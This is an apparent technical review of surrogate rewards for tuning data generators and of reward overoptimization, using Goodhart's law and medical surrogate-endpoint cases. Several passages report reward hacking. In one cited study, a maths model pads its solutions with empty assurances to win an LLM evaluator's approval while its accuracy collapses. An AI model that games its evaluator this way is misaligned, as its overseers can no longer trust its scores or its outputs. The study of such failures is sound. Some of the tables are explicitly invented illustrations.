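In the coding experiments, the generator, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, writes a Python function, ten inputs and a hint. The solver sees the hint and the results for five inputs, and must write a function that gives the right results for the other five. Because the generator's code determines the right results, no vote is needed. For mathematics, the researchers scored a problem only if two stronger models agreed on its answer in all four of their attempts.

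On held-out coding tasks for a solver with 3 billion parameters, the probe's balanced accuracy was only 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was also a poor guide to which probe would train a generator well, since a probe that gives nearly every task the same score gives the generator no direction. Across 12 probes, the variance of the reward before training correlated with the later rise in reward at r = 0.74. Among the six coding probes alone, the correlation was −0.20, so the researchers use variance only to rule out probes whose scores barely vary.

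The baseline is a generator trained with the solver's actual attempts as the reward. The table compares results on coding tasks for the 3-billion-parameter solver. In every row, the solver itself attempted the new tasks. The third column is the first divided by the second.

| Reward for the generator | In band, all tasks | Valid tasks | In band, valid tasks only | Largest topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
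| None (untuned) | 10.1% | 66.5% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| Solver's attempts | 14.04% | 90.7% | 15.5% | – |
| One probe | 19.95% | 90.9% | 22.0% | 73.5% |
| Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 83.5% | 20.7% | 68.5% |
| Probe plus a second probe trained on its false positives | 15.3% | 84.0% | 18.3% | 32.1% |
| Probe plus a second probe aimed at the dominant topic | 13.7% | 89.1% | 15.4% | 40.7% |

In the first column, the generator trained on the probe gained 9.9 percentage points and the one trained on the solver's attempts gained 3.95. The third column shows that the generator trained on the solver's attempts learned to write valid tasks, but its valid tasks were hardly more likely to fall in the band than before. Training on the probe improved both validity and the share of valid tasks in the band, although better validity alone would have raised the total from 10.1% to about 13.8%.

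The probe result is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.62 points. Wolf and colleagues report no spread for the solver baseline. They also used screening runs to choose PROPEL's KL penalty and the stopping point, and this may have favoured PROPEL.

The paper counts 22,592 solver trials for the probe and 53,664 for the baseline, but the probe's figure is probably too low. It equals eight trials for each of 2,824 tasks, which is exactly the 80% of the probe's 3,530-task dataset used for fitting. The count therefore seems to omit the tasks used for validation and testing, as well as those the researchers discarded to get equal numbers inside and outside the band. If the untuned generator produced tasks in the band at its usual rate when it wrote the original pool, finding the 1,765 tasks in the band would have taken about 11,600 valid tasks, or 93,000 trials. A trainer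 can reuse those labels in later runs, whereas the baseline needs new trials each time.

Other experiments gave mixed results. In mathematics, the in-band share of problems with agreed answers rose from 24.7% to 41.9% for the 3-billion-parameter solver and from 16.6% to 27.9% for a 7-billion-parameter one. For software engineering, a 27-billion-parameter generator planted bugs in real code, and the target was one or two successful repairs in three attempts. On code from projects that the generator had not trained on, the in-band share doubled from 6 of 61 bugs to 29 of 148, but these numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

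The share of bugs that the solver never fixed rose much more, from 18% to 61%. The reward climbed steadily during this training, so the generator learned to make harder bugs, but most were too hard for the solver to fix.

### Topic collapse and three remedies

The single probe succeeded on code, but the generated tasks became less varied. About 74% involved sorting or ordering, up from 32% for the untuned generator. If a probe has learned that sorting tasks often fall in the band, it will score them highly, and the reward for them doesn't fall as more are generated.

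A stronger KL penalty kept the generator's topics closer to the original mix but reduced the in-band share. At a penalty weight of 0.02, the mathematics generator collapsed completely. The researchers chose 0.1 for mathematics and 0.05 for code, the setting that still produced the 74%.

The second remedy was to reward each task with the lower of two probes' scores, so that a task had to score well on both to earn a high reward. With the 3-billion-parameter solver, the largest topic's share fell only from 73.5% to 68.5%, well within the variation between runs. With the 7-billion-parameter solver, it fell from 67% to 54%, but the in-band share also fell, from 12.6% to 9.8%. The untuned generator's in-band share was 5.3%.

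In the third approach, Wolf and colleagues trained a second probe to reject tasks that the first had scored highly but that fell outside the band when the solver attempted them. The reward again used the lower score. This brought the largest topic back to 32% and kept about half of the gain in the in-band share. The approach looks like the best of the three, but it has been tested in only one run and needs further solver trials to find the probe's mistakes. A version aimed at the dominant topic reduced the concentration less, and its valid tasks fell in the band no more often than the untuned generator's.

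The second probe could not replace the first. When the researchers used it alone, the generator switched from sorting to easy string manipulation, which made up 99.9% of its valid tasks. For 89% of all the generator's tasks, the solver succeeded on every attempt.

### Two different direct measurements

The SOAR and PROPEL experiments measured different things. In SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues found that a student's improvement on problems somebody wanted solved made a better reward than difficulty, which favours direct measurement over a surrogate. PROPEL's direct measurement is itself a difficulty reward. The probe beat it at producing tasks of a certain difficulty, which appears to favour the surrogate.

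The solver in PROPEL never trains on the tasks. An appendix mentions fine-tuning a solver on bugs from the held-out projects, but the paper reports no results from it. PROPEL is therefore evidence that a prediction requiring little compute can replace a compute-intensive measurement of difficulty. SOAR addresses whether difficulty can replace measured learner progress, but its results come from one 3-billion-parameter model on problems where that model had stalled.

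Two of the coding tasks that Wolf and colleagues print count as useful because the solver succeeded on each in two of eight attempts. One sorts a list, computes running totals and returns the last total, which is the sum of the list. The other sorts a list and returns its sum if the number of items is even. A model could practise on many such tasks without learning much about programming. The researchers picked the shortest examples, though, so others may have more substance.

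### How a prediction can beat a measurement

Eight attempts give a rough estimate of difficulty. A task that the solver solves 25% of the time has a 79% chance of landing in the band. The chance is 36% at a true solve rate of 50%, and 34% at a rate of 5%. The generator writes tasks in groups of four, and at first only one task in ten is in the band. If the four are independent, 65% of groups contain no in-band task. In those groups, the solver's attempts can at most separate valid tasks from invalid ones, which fits the baseline's results in the table.

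The probe gives every valid task its own score, so every group can provide a direction for the update. It also combines information from thousands of earlier attempts, while the baseline uses each result for only one update.

Suppose one kind of task lands in the band 20% of the time and another kind 5%. With one task of each kind, the measured result ranks the better kind higher in 19% of cases and lower in 4%, and the remaining 77% are ties. A probe that recognises each kind correctly 70% of the time ranks them correctly in 49% of cases and wrongly in 9%. The probe produces more wrong rankings than the measurement, but also many more correct ones, because the measurement usually shows no difference.

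The probe's advantage should shrink with longer training. The measurement's errors are random and average out over many updates, but the probe repeats the same errors, so the generator can learn to produce tasks that the probe overrates. The baseline trained for only 30 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether or when measurement would overtake the probe.

Measured progress is noisy in the same way. In SOAR, one extra correct answer among the 64 hard problems changes a student's accuracy by 1.6 points, more than the average gain of one point that triggers a new starting student. A trainer could fit a predictor to measured progress instead of solve rates and use it to score new problems, though none of these papers tried this. It would combine SOAR's target with PROPEL's low compute per reward, but each training example for the predictor would require training a student several times.

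## Testing a surrogate before optimising it

The hospital with heart failure patients wants to maximise the AUC of a logistic regression on real patients. Each measurement of that AUC uses some of its privacy budget, whereas correlation similarity needs only noisy statistics that the hospital can release once. The hospital might therefore use correlation similarity as the reward, if it had reason to believe that raising the similarity would raise the AUC. It can test this before tuning:

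1. Build at least ten variants of the generator. They should differ in ways that tuning might also change it, and a few should have deliberate faults, such as scrambled labels.
2. Draw several synthetic datasets from each variant and compute the surrogate on each.
3. Train the users' learner on the same datasets and measure the true objective on real patients who played no part in computing the surrogate. The hospital can use the 500 patients reserved for stopping decisions, which leaves the audit set unopened.
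4. Compare the two rankings, first across all variants and then among those with the highest surrogate scores.
5. Repeat the comparison with the other learner in the specification, and with generators retrained from new random seeds.
6. Tune one variant against the surrogate for a short time, then measure the true objective again.

The hospital can immediately drop any surrogate that gives nearly every variant the same score, as Wolf and colleagues did with some of their probes. The measurements on real patients count towards the hospital's privacy limit of ε = 2. If they leave too little of that limit for training, the hospital could run the test on a public patient dataset with similar columns, though the result would be weaker evidence about its own files.

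### Ten invented variants

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is an average over five synthetic datasets, with the rank in brackets.

| Variant | Correlation similarity | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large network, long training | 0.97 (1) | 0.696 (4) | 0.681 (5) |
| B: medium network, long training | 0.96 (2) | 0.708 (1) | 0.702 (2) |
| C: as B, unusual patients removed | 0.95 (3) | 0.688 (6) | 0.672 (6) |
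| D: medium network, medium training | 0.94 (4) | 0.704 (2) | 0.709 (1) |
| E: small network, long training | 0.93 (5) | 0.701 (3) | 0.698 (3) |
| F: small network, medium training | 0.91 (6) | 0.692 (5) | 0.690 (4) |
| G: medium network, extra privacy noise | 0.86 (7) | 0.664 (8) | 0.668 (7) |
| H: medium network, short training | 0.84 (8) | 0.671 (7) | 0.655 (8) |
| I: some readmission labels scrambled | 0.75 (9) | 0.625 (10) | 0.618 (10) |
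| J: several columns partly shuffled | 0.71 (10) | 0.632 (9) | 0.624 (9) |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the ranks. If d is the difference between a variant's two ranks and n is the number of variants, then without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

For the logistic regression, the squared differences add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/990 = 0.81. Another way to measure agreement is to count pairs. The ten variants form 45 pairs, and the surrogate ranks the variant with the higher AUC first in 37 of them, or 82%.

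Ten variants don't determine ρ very precisely. An approximate 95% interval can be calculated from the transformed value ½ · ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which has a standard error of about √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)). Here the interval for ρ runs from 0.26 to 0.96. With forty variants and the same ρ, it would run from 0.63 to 0.90.

The correlation is also high mostly because the surrogate separates bad variants from good ones. Among the five variants with the highest similarity, ρ is −0.10, and the surrogate ranks only five of the ten pairs correctly. Tuning usually starts from a good generator, so agreement among the top variants matters more than the overall correlation.

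Top-k regret expresses this as a loss, the gap between the best variant overall and the best among the k that the surrogate ranks highest. If the hospital takes the surrogate's first choice, A, it loses 0.012 of AUC. If it measures the AUC of the top two and keeps the better one, it loses nothing. A surrogate can therefore be good enough for drawing up a shortlist but too crude to use as a reward.

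With boosted trees, ρ falls to 0.73 overall and to −0.30 among the top five. Noise may explain some of the disagreement near the top. If the AUC varies with a standard deviation of 0.012 between datasets from the same variant, an average of five has a standard error of about 0.005. That noise would account for about 3% of the variance in the logistic regression's AUC across all ten variants, but about half of the variance among the top five. It would therefore be sensible to draw more datasets from the top variants before judging the surrogate. The small number of test patients adds an error of about 0.03 to each AUC, but all the variants share most of this error because they are tested on the same patients.

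### Small models in place of large ones

Comparing learners is harder when the user's model is too large to train repeatedly. The trainer then has to rely on a small model. Two studies of language models have tested whether small models rank training data in the same order as larger ones. Both compared fixed text corpora, not the output of tuned generators.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. They used three random seeds, but stopped two of the three runs early at the smaller sizes. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the small models' results identified the corpus that produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results from the 150-million-parameter models identified the better corpus in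 about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute needed to train the 1-billion-parameter models.

The researchers also fitted curves to results from several model sizes and extrapolated them. In principle, this can predict when one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at a single size can't do. The observed trends often crossed, but none of the eight extrapolation methods beat the single-size ranking for the same compute.

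How well small models predicted the ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they predicted it with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions stayed close to chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the target models. Magnusson and colleagues attribute such differences partly to noise and spread, as in the invented table. By their account, a benchmark predicts well if scores differ more between corpora than between repeated runs on one corpus. Even at 1 billion parameters, accuracy on most tasks had a standard deviation between seeds of up to two percentage points for some corpora.

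The small models gave better predictions when the researchers scored them by the average probability they assigned to the correct answer instead of by accuracy, while still judging the large models by accuracy. Predictions for several benchmarks, including two coding tests, were then more than 80% accurate with 0.01% of the target compute, but those for two mathematics benchmarks stayed near chance. The margin over the best wrong answer, which looked promising in the study of radio signals, gave no such benefit on the five tasks where raw probability helped most.

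*DataDecide* gave every corpus the same training settings at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation*, object that a company would tune its large model's settings to the chosen data. They therefore ranked 23 corpora by the loss of a large model after tuning its learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) separately for each corpus. The large models had 774 million or 1 billion parameters and the small ones 70 to 125 million. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

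The small models' learning rate mattered most. At standard rates, their ranking of the corpora had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with that of the tuned 774-million-parameter model. With rates well below 0.0001, the correlation exceeded 0.92 for all three families of small model. A slight change in the rate could reverse a comparison. For example, one corpus beat a more strictly deduplicated version of itself at one common learning rate but lost to it at a slightly higher one.

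Wang and colleagues explain the reversals with a single training step. For learning rate η, the reduction in validation loss is approximately

η · a − ½ · η² · b

where a is the dot product of the training and validation gradients, and b measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step. Suppose one corpus has a = 1.0 and b = 40, and another has a = 0.8 and b = 10. At η = 0.001, the first reduces the loss by 0.00098 and the second by 0.00080. At η = 0.02, the reductions are 0.012 and 0.014, so the order has flipped. At a tiny learning rate only a matters, and its ranking changes little between small and large models.

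Other settings had less effect. With small learning rates, correlations stayed above 0.90 for batch sizes from 32 to 256 and for weight decay from 0.001 to 1. In a smaller test with 14 corpora, they stayed above 0.85 when the amount of training text per parameter varied by a factor of eight. Small learning rates also kept the regret from shortlisting only a few corpora consistently low, whereas at standard rates it could exceed 0.25 in validation loss.

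A trainer who computes rewards with a small learner can easily try a lower learning rate, which also reduces the variation between seeds. But it may make repetition harder to detect. The quantity a is the same dot product as in a one-step influence score, which scores the hundredth copy of a record as highly as the first. A learner that hardly moves from its starting point has much the same problem, and Wang and colleagues suggest that loosely deduplicated data favour smaller learning rates. Their experiments never train on the same text twice, and they leave repeated passes for later work. Nobody has shown that the high correlations hold once a generator starts producing near-copies that raise its score.

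### The heartbeat drugs

In a well-known case from medicine, a surrogate predicted the outcome until doctors acted on it. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also save lives.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, and 1,727 of them had their extra beats suppressed. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to continue with an active drug or take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of 725 on the matching placebos. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count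 of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The drugs had already reduced the surrogate, extra heartbeats, in every patient who entered the randomised phase, so weak suppression can't explain the result. Extra beats predicted death among patients who weren't treated for them, but reducing the beats with these drugs didn't bring the lower risk that normally accompanies having fewer.

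The ten variants provide the same kind of evidence as the untreated patients. In the table, longer training improves many relationships in the synthetic data at once, including those that raise correlation similarity and those that make a readmission model accurate, so the two scores rise together. Tuning against similarity can raise it in other ways, for example by improving the 66 correlations that don't involve readmission. The correlation between the two scores before tuning can't show how tuning will raise similarity.

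### Prentice's criterion

In the year of CAST's first results, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test that finds no effect of the treatment on the surrogate should also be a valid test for no effect on the true endpoint. In practice this requires the surrogate to capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the true endpoint:

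P( T | S, Z ) = P( T | S )

Once we know a patient's surrogate value (S), knowing their treatment (Z) should not improve our prediction of the true endpoint (T). The surrogate must also predict the true endpoint, or irrelevant measurements would meet this condition too.

For a generator, Z indicates whether a dataset comes from before or after tuning, S is the dataset's surrogate score and T is its true objective. The hospital can test the condition by comparing tuned and untuned generators with the same surrogate score. Variant F has a similarity of 0.91 and an AUC of 0.692, while untuned B has 0.96 and 0.708. If the condition holds and the hospital tunes F until its similarity reaches 0.96, its AUC should rise to about 0.708. If the AUC stays at 0.692, tuning has raised similarity without the usual gain in AUC.

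The criterion is difficult to verify in a medical trial. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to statistical software, attributes this mainly to low statistical power, since a small trial can easily miss a remaining effect of treatment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. The criterion is easier to verify when training a generator, because the trainer can draw as many datasets as they are able to score.

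### Agreement across many trials

In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) use data from several trials instead of one. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α_i, and on the true endpoint, β_i, then fit a line that predicts β from α. A surrogate is valid at the trial level if the line's R² is close to 1, meaning that the line explains nearly all the variation in β.

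*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a measurement can predict individual patients' survival even when a treatment's effect on it does not predict the treatment's effect on survival. One reason is that the treatment can also affect survival directly. If a drug's toxicity increases with its effect on the surrogate, improving the surrogate may bring no benefit.

A short tuning run can serve as a trial. For each run, α is the change in the surrogate from the start of the run, and β is the change in the true objective. The runs should differ in starting generator, random seed and KL penalty, and if possible in the real sample. The hospital should check the sign of the fitted line's slope as well as R², because R² would also be near 1 if the true objective reliably fell as the surrogate rose.

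### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate that passes such criteria can still give a result like CAST's. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, show that a treatment can make the true endpoint worse even when the treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the true endpoint. They call this the surrogate paradox, and it can occur with surrogates that satisfy several standard definitions.

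This can happen even when the treatment has no direct effect. In this invented example, a generator produces three kinds of dataset, and the AUC depends only on the surrogate score.

| Surrogate score | AUC | Share before tuning | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.92 | 0.71 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 10% | 80% |

Before tuning, the score and the AUC have a correlation of 0.68. Tuning raises the average score from 0.920 to 0.962 but lowers the average AUC from 0.698 to 0.680. Prentice's equation holds exactly, since datasets with the same score have the same AUC before and after tuning. The average AUC falls because tuning replaces the middle group, which has a good AUC, with datasets at both extremes.

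*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* also warns that the usual statistical tests of a surrogate can't fully rule out the paradox. To find out whether tuning helps, a trainer therefore has to measure the true objective after some tuning.

### A short pilot

For the pilot, the hospital starts from variant B and tunes it with the same reward, penalty and update rule it plans to use later. It saves the generator at several points. From each saved version it draws twenty datasets, trains the users' learner on them and measures the AUC. The numbers below are again invented.

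| Updates | Correlation similarity | AUC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.708 |
| 50 | 0.970 | 0.714 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.717 |
| 200 | 0.986 | 0.706 |
| 400 | 0.992 | 0.688 |

The surrogate rises throughout the pilot, but the AUC peaks at 100 updates and ends well below its starting value. The rank correlation between the two is −0.60 in the pilot, compared with 0.81 across the untuned variants. If training on real data gives an AUC of 0.72, the last generator would also fail the hospital's release condition, which allows a shortfall of 0.03.

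With twenty datasets per point, the difference between two AUCs has a standard error of about 0.004. The gain of 0.009 by update 100 is a little over two standard errors, and the later fall is much clearer. The standard error covers only the random draw of datasets. With another seed, the AUC might start to fall earlier or later, so the hospital should run at least three pilots with different seeds.

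The pilot must also use the learner that the users will train. If a small learner is used in both the reward and the check, the check could miss the same problems as the reward. When the users' model is very large, it may be best to spend most of the budget on one or two true measurements late in the pilot and use the small model to test the untuned variants.

### Where the medical analogy fails

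Some of the differences favour the trainer. A trainer can keep a copy of the reference generator, tune another copy and compare them directly, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo. Patients died because of the failure in CAST, while a failed pilot uses up compute and some privacy budget.

In other respects, a surrogate is harder to trust for a generator than for a drug. A drug's chemistry stays fixed while doctors measure its effect on the surrogate, but a tuned generator changes at every update in whatever direction raises its score, so repeated updates can exploit the surrogate's weaknesses. A criterion strict enough for a surrogate in a drug trial may therefore be too lenient for one used as a reward.

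Pilots also resemble one another more than medical trials do. They usually share a reference generator and a set of real patients, so ten pilots provide less independent evidence than ten trials in different hospitals. Each patient in a trial also has both a surrogate value and an outcome, whereas the true objective is defined only for a whole dataset, so the hospital can't check a reward for single records one record at a time. It has to tune a generator with the reward and measure the true objective on the resulting datasets.

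### Accept, limit or reject

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the trainer should fix them before seeing the results.

| Decision | Untuned variants | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The surrogate ranks the variants well overall and near the top, for every learner in the specification | The true objective rises with the surrogate in every pilot, for as long as the planned tuning run |
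| Accept for limited optimisation | The ranking is good overall but uncertain near the top | The true objective rises clearly at first, then levels off or falls |
| Reject | The scores hardly vary, or the ranking is no better than chance | The true objective doesn't rise by more than the noise, or a floor fails from the start |

If the two kinds of evidence disagree, the pilot result should take precedence. The coding probe in PROPEL had a balanced accuracy of only 65% on held-out tasks, yet tuning against it nearly doubled the in-band share of all generated tasks, from 10.1% to 19.95%.

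Passing the pilots qualifies a surrogate only for the amount of tuning they tested. KL divergence from the reference generator is a better measure of that amount than the number of updates, because a higher learning rate moves the generator further with each update. The trainer can record the divergence at every pilot checkpoint.

In the invented example, the hospital would accept correlation similarity for limited optimisation if two more pilots also improved up to update 100. It would record each pilot's divergence at update 100 and use the smallest of the three values as its limit. The pilots can't settle the floor for patients with severe kidney disease, because only about 30 of the 500 test patients have it. If the hospital later changes the learner, the penalty or the reference generator, it needs new pilots.

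## How optimisation separates a surrogate from the goal, and what limits it

In the hospital's invented pilot, correlation similarity kept rising while the AUC peaked at 100 updates and then fell. Even without tuning, selection alone can start to separate a surrogate from the goal. Suppose a generator produces 100 datasets and the hospital keeps the one with the highest surrogate score. If the surrogate and the goal are jointly normal with correlation r, the chosen dataset scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the surrogate but only 2.5r on the goal, which is 2.0 at r = 0.8 and 1.25 at r = 0.5.

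A high score can come from a good dataset or from a lucky error, and picking the highest score favours both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the surrogate as the goal plus independent normal noise. Each unit that selection adds to the surrogate then adds, on average, this much to the goal:

Var(goal) / ( Var(goal) + Var(noise) )

The ratio equals r², or 0.64 at r = 0.8. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

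In this model, selecting harder on the surrogate always improves the goal score. The best of 10,000 datasets would score 3.9 on the surrogate and, at r = 0.8, 3.1 on the goal. The fall in the pilot must therefore have another cause, such as errors that aren't normally distributed or a surrogate that fails on unusual data.

### Errors with heavy tails

Trainers usually rely on the KL penalty to keep a generator away from data on which the surrogate fails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can be useless if the surrogate's error has a heavy tail. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so huge errors are rare but still likely enough to matter.

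Suppose a record's error under the reference generator exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. The average error is then 1.5, and one record in a billion has an error above 1,000. If the tuned generator produces such records once in a thousand and otherwise matches the reference, the average error doubles to 3.0. The KL divergence from the reference is only 0.013, because 99.9% of the records still come from the old distribution. If it instead produces errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 records, the average rises just as much and the divergence is only 0.002. In both cases the reward rises while the penalty stays close to zero and the goal hardly changes. If the error were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.013 could raise its average by at most 0.16 standard deviations.

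Kwa and colleagues show that such a generator exists for any target reward and any divergence above zero. If the error and the goal are independent and both have light tails, weakening the penalty instead raises the goal without limit, provided the goal has no upper limit.

Tuning may never find the bad solution. A run that draws 5,000 records per update would draw a one-in-a-billion record about once in 200,000 updates. Kwa and colleagues also expect that reward and divergence would usually grow together. They tested two open reward models for chatbots, and the scores on realistic text looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. Influence scores and metagradients for single records may have different tails, which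 a trainer could check by plotting the scores of a few thousand records from the reference generator.

A bounded reward rules out this failure. AUC and a discriminator's probability are already bounded, and *Montessori-Instruct* uses only the sign of each influence score. A trainer can also clip large scores, but this undervalues a record that deserves its high score, such as the only example of a rare disease.

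Even when the surrogate's errors have light tails, they can limit how much selection improves the goal if they depend on the goal. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normally distributed and the surrogate has errors only for outputs whose goal value is within one standard deviation of the average. These errors average zero and have light tails, but they are larger than the natural spread of the goal, so the highest scores mostly go to ordinary outputs with large errors. The average goal value of the selected outputs never gets much above one standard deviation, however hard the trainer selects.

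### When tuning counts as reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting point. Applied to a data generator, the definition has two conditions: the surrogate correlates positively with the goal over the reference generator's output, and tuning the generator to raise the surrogate leaves the goal lower than it was for the reference generator. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short commutes when cars drove normally, but self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while other cars waited.

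By this definition, reward hacking had occurred in the pilot by update 400, when the AUC was 0.688, down from 0.708 at the start. At update 200 it was 0.706, too close to the starting value to tell. The AUC had already been falling for up to 100 updates by then, so a trainer who waits for hacking in this sense will react late.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on what the goal gains. With both gains in standard deviations of the reference generator's output,

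goal gain ≥ (1/r) · ( surrogate gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(x)/π_ref(x) − 1 over the tuned generator's output. The table applies the formula to selection with r = 0.8. Its fifth column assumes that the surrogate and the goal are jointly normal.

| Datasets to choose from | KL divergence | χ² | Surrogate gain | Goal gain if normal | Guaranteed goal gain |
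|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 9.26 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3.61 | 49.3 | 2.51 | 2.01 | −2.13 |

The guarantee disappears just above 20 datasets because it has to cover every relationship between the two scores with the same correlation, including ones in which the surrogate fails badly on the datasets that selection favours. If the two scores were normally distributed, the goal would keep improving beyond that point.

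The guarantee disappears much sooner for a generator that draws records independently. Suppose tuning changes the frequency of each type of patient by about 3%, which gives a χ² of 0.001 per record. For a dataset of 5,000 records, χ² is 1.001^5000 − 1, or about 147. The term to subtract is then 7.3 standard deviations, but this change can raise an average of record scores by at most about 2.2 standard deviations. Applying the formula to single records stops χ² from growing with the size of the dataset, but it requires a goal that is a sum of separate contributions from records, and the hospital's goal is not. The hospital can therefore use the penalty from this work, but probably not the guarantee.

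The proposed objective is

surrogate − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

where σ is the surrogate's standard deviation over the reference generator's output. A better surrogate needs a smaller penalty. If tuning makes a type of record 100 times as common, each such record contributes log 100, or 4.6, to the KL divergence and 99 to χ², so the chi-squared penalty is much harsher on unusual records.

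In the chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the starting model had a median true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Having some penalty mattered far more than which one, since the two differed by only 0.13 and the KL results varied by 0.27 between random seeds. Both penalised results use the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and a trainer would need to measure true reward to choose the weight that way.

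### Fitted curves and the number of labels

Gao and colleagues produced the best-known measurements of how a goal falls under tuning. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and compared 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those comparisons and used them as surrogates, either to pick the best of n answers or as the reward in reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score R followed

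R = d · ( α − β · d ) for the best of n

R = d · ( α − β · log d ) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) in the first case and at d = e^(α/β − 1) in the second. After fitting the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000, Gao and colleagues used it to predict results up to 60,000. They attribute the β term mainly to surrogates failing on answers unlike their training data. If longer answers were better in the training data, for instance, the surrogate may go on rewarding length when it no longer helps. Larger surrogates had a smaller β.

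Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe divergence found with one method doesn't carry over to another. The KL penalty raised the surrogate score at a given divergence but not the true score, which widened the gap between them. For the true score, the penalty acted only like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL penalty result may be sensitive to their training settings.

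*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the rise and fall in win rates is better established than the exact formula.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of labels affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true scores are normal with standard deviation σ, and the surrogate learns from M comparisons. A generator within a KL divergence K of its starting point can then gain at most

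σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), further tuning has no more information about the goal to use. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak true score rose in line with √(log M). For the smallest surrogate this explained 99.2% of the variation, though log M did almost as well at 99.0%. The practical message is discouraging, since 500 times as many labels raise √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model, and another language model supplied the labels.

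None of these studies tuned a data generator. They used a score for each answer as the goal, and a large reward model can compute that score without training a learner.

### A reward that rose while accuracy collapsed

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer school mathematics problems. The failure they found is a clear example of drift, although they did not train a data generator. An evaluator, also a language model, read each solution followed by the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". In the main experiment, the model being trained was also the evaluator.

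At first this worked almost as well as checking against the true answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun padding its solutions with empty assurances that its answer was the only logical one, or repeating the final answer many times, and the evaluator scored these solutions highly. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the collapse occurred without the unbounded errors that Kwa and colleagues describe.

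Adding evaluators did not help. The researchers averaged the scores of four models, three of them frozen, and the reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The formula for averaging shows when an ensemble can work. If each of m surrogates has error variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation c, the average has error variance

s² · ( c + (1 − c)/m )

If s² equals the variance of the goal, one surrogate has a correlation of 0.71 with the goal. Averaging four surrogates raises this to 0.89 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.74 if the correlation between their errors is c = 0.8. Tuning makes the problem worse because it favours outputs that all the surrogates overrate. PROPEL based its reward on the lower of two probe scores, which did little against topic collapse, perhaps for the same reason.

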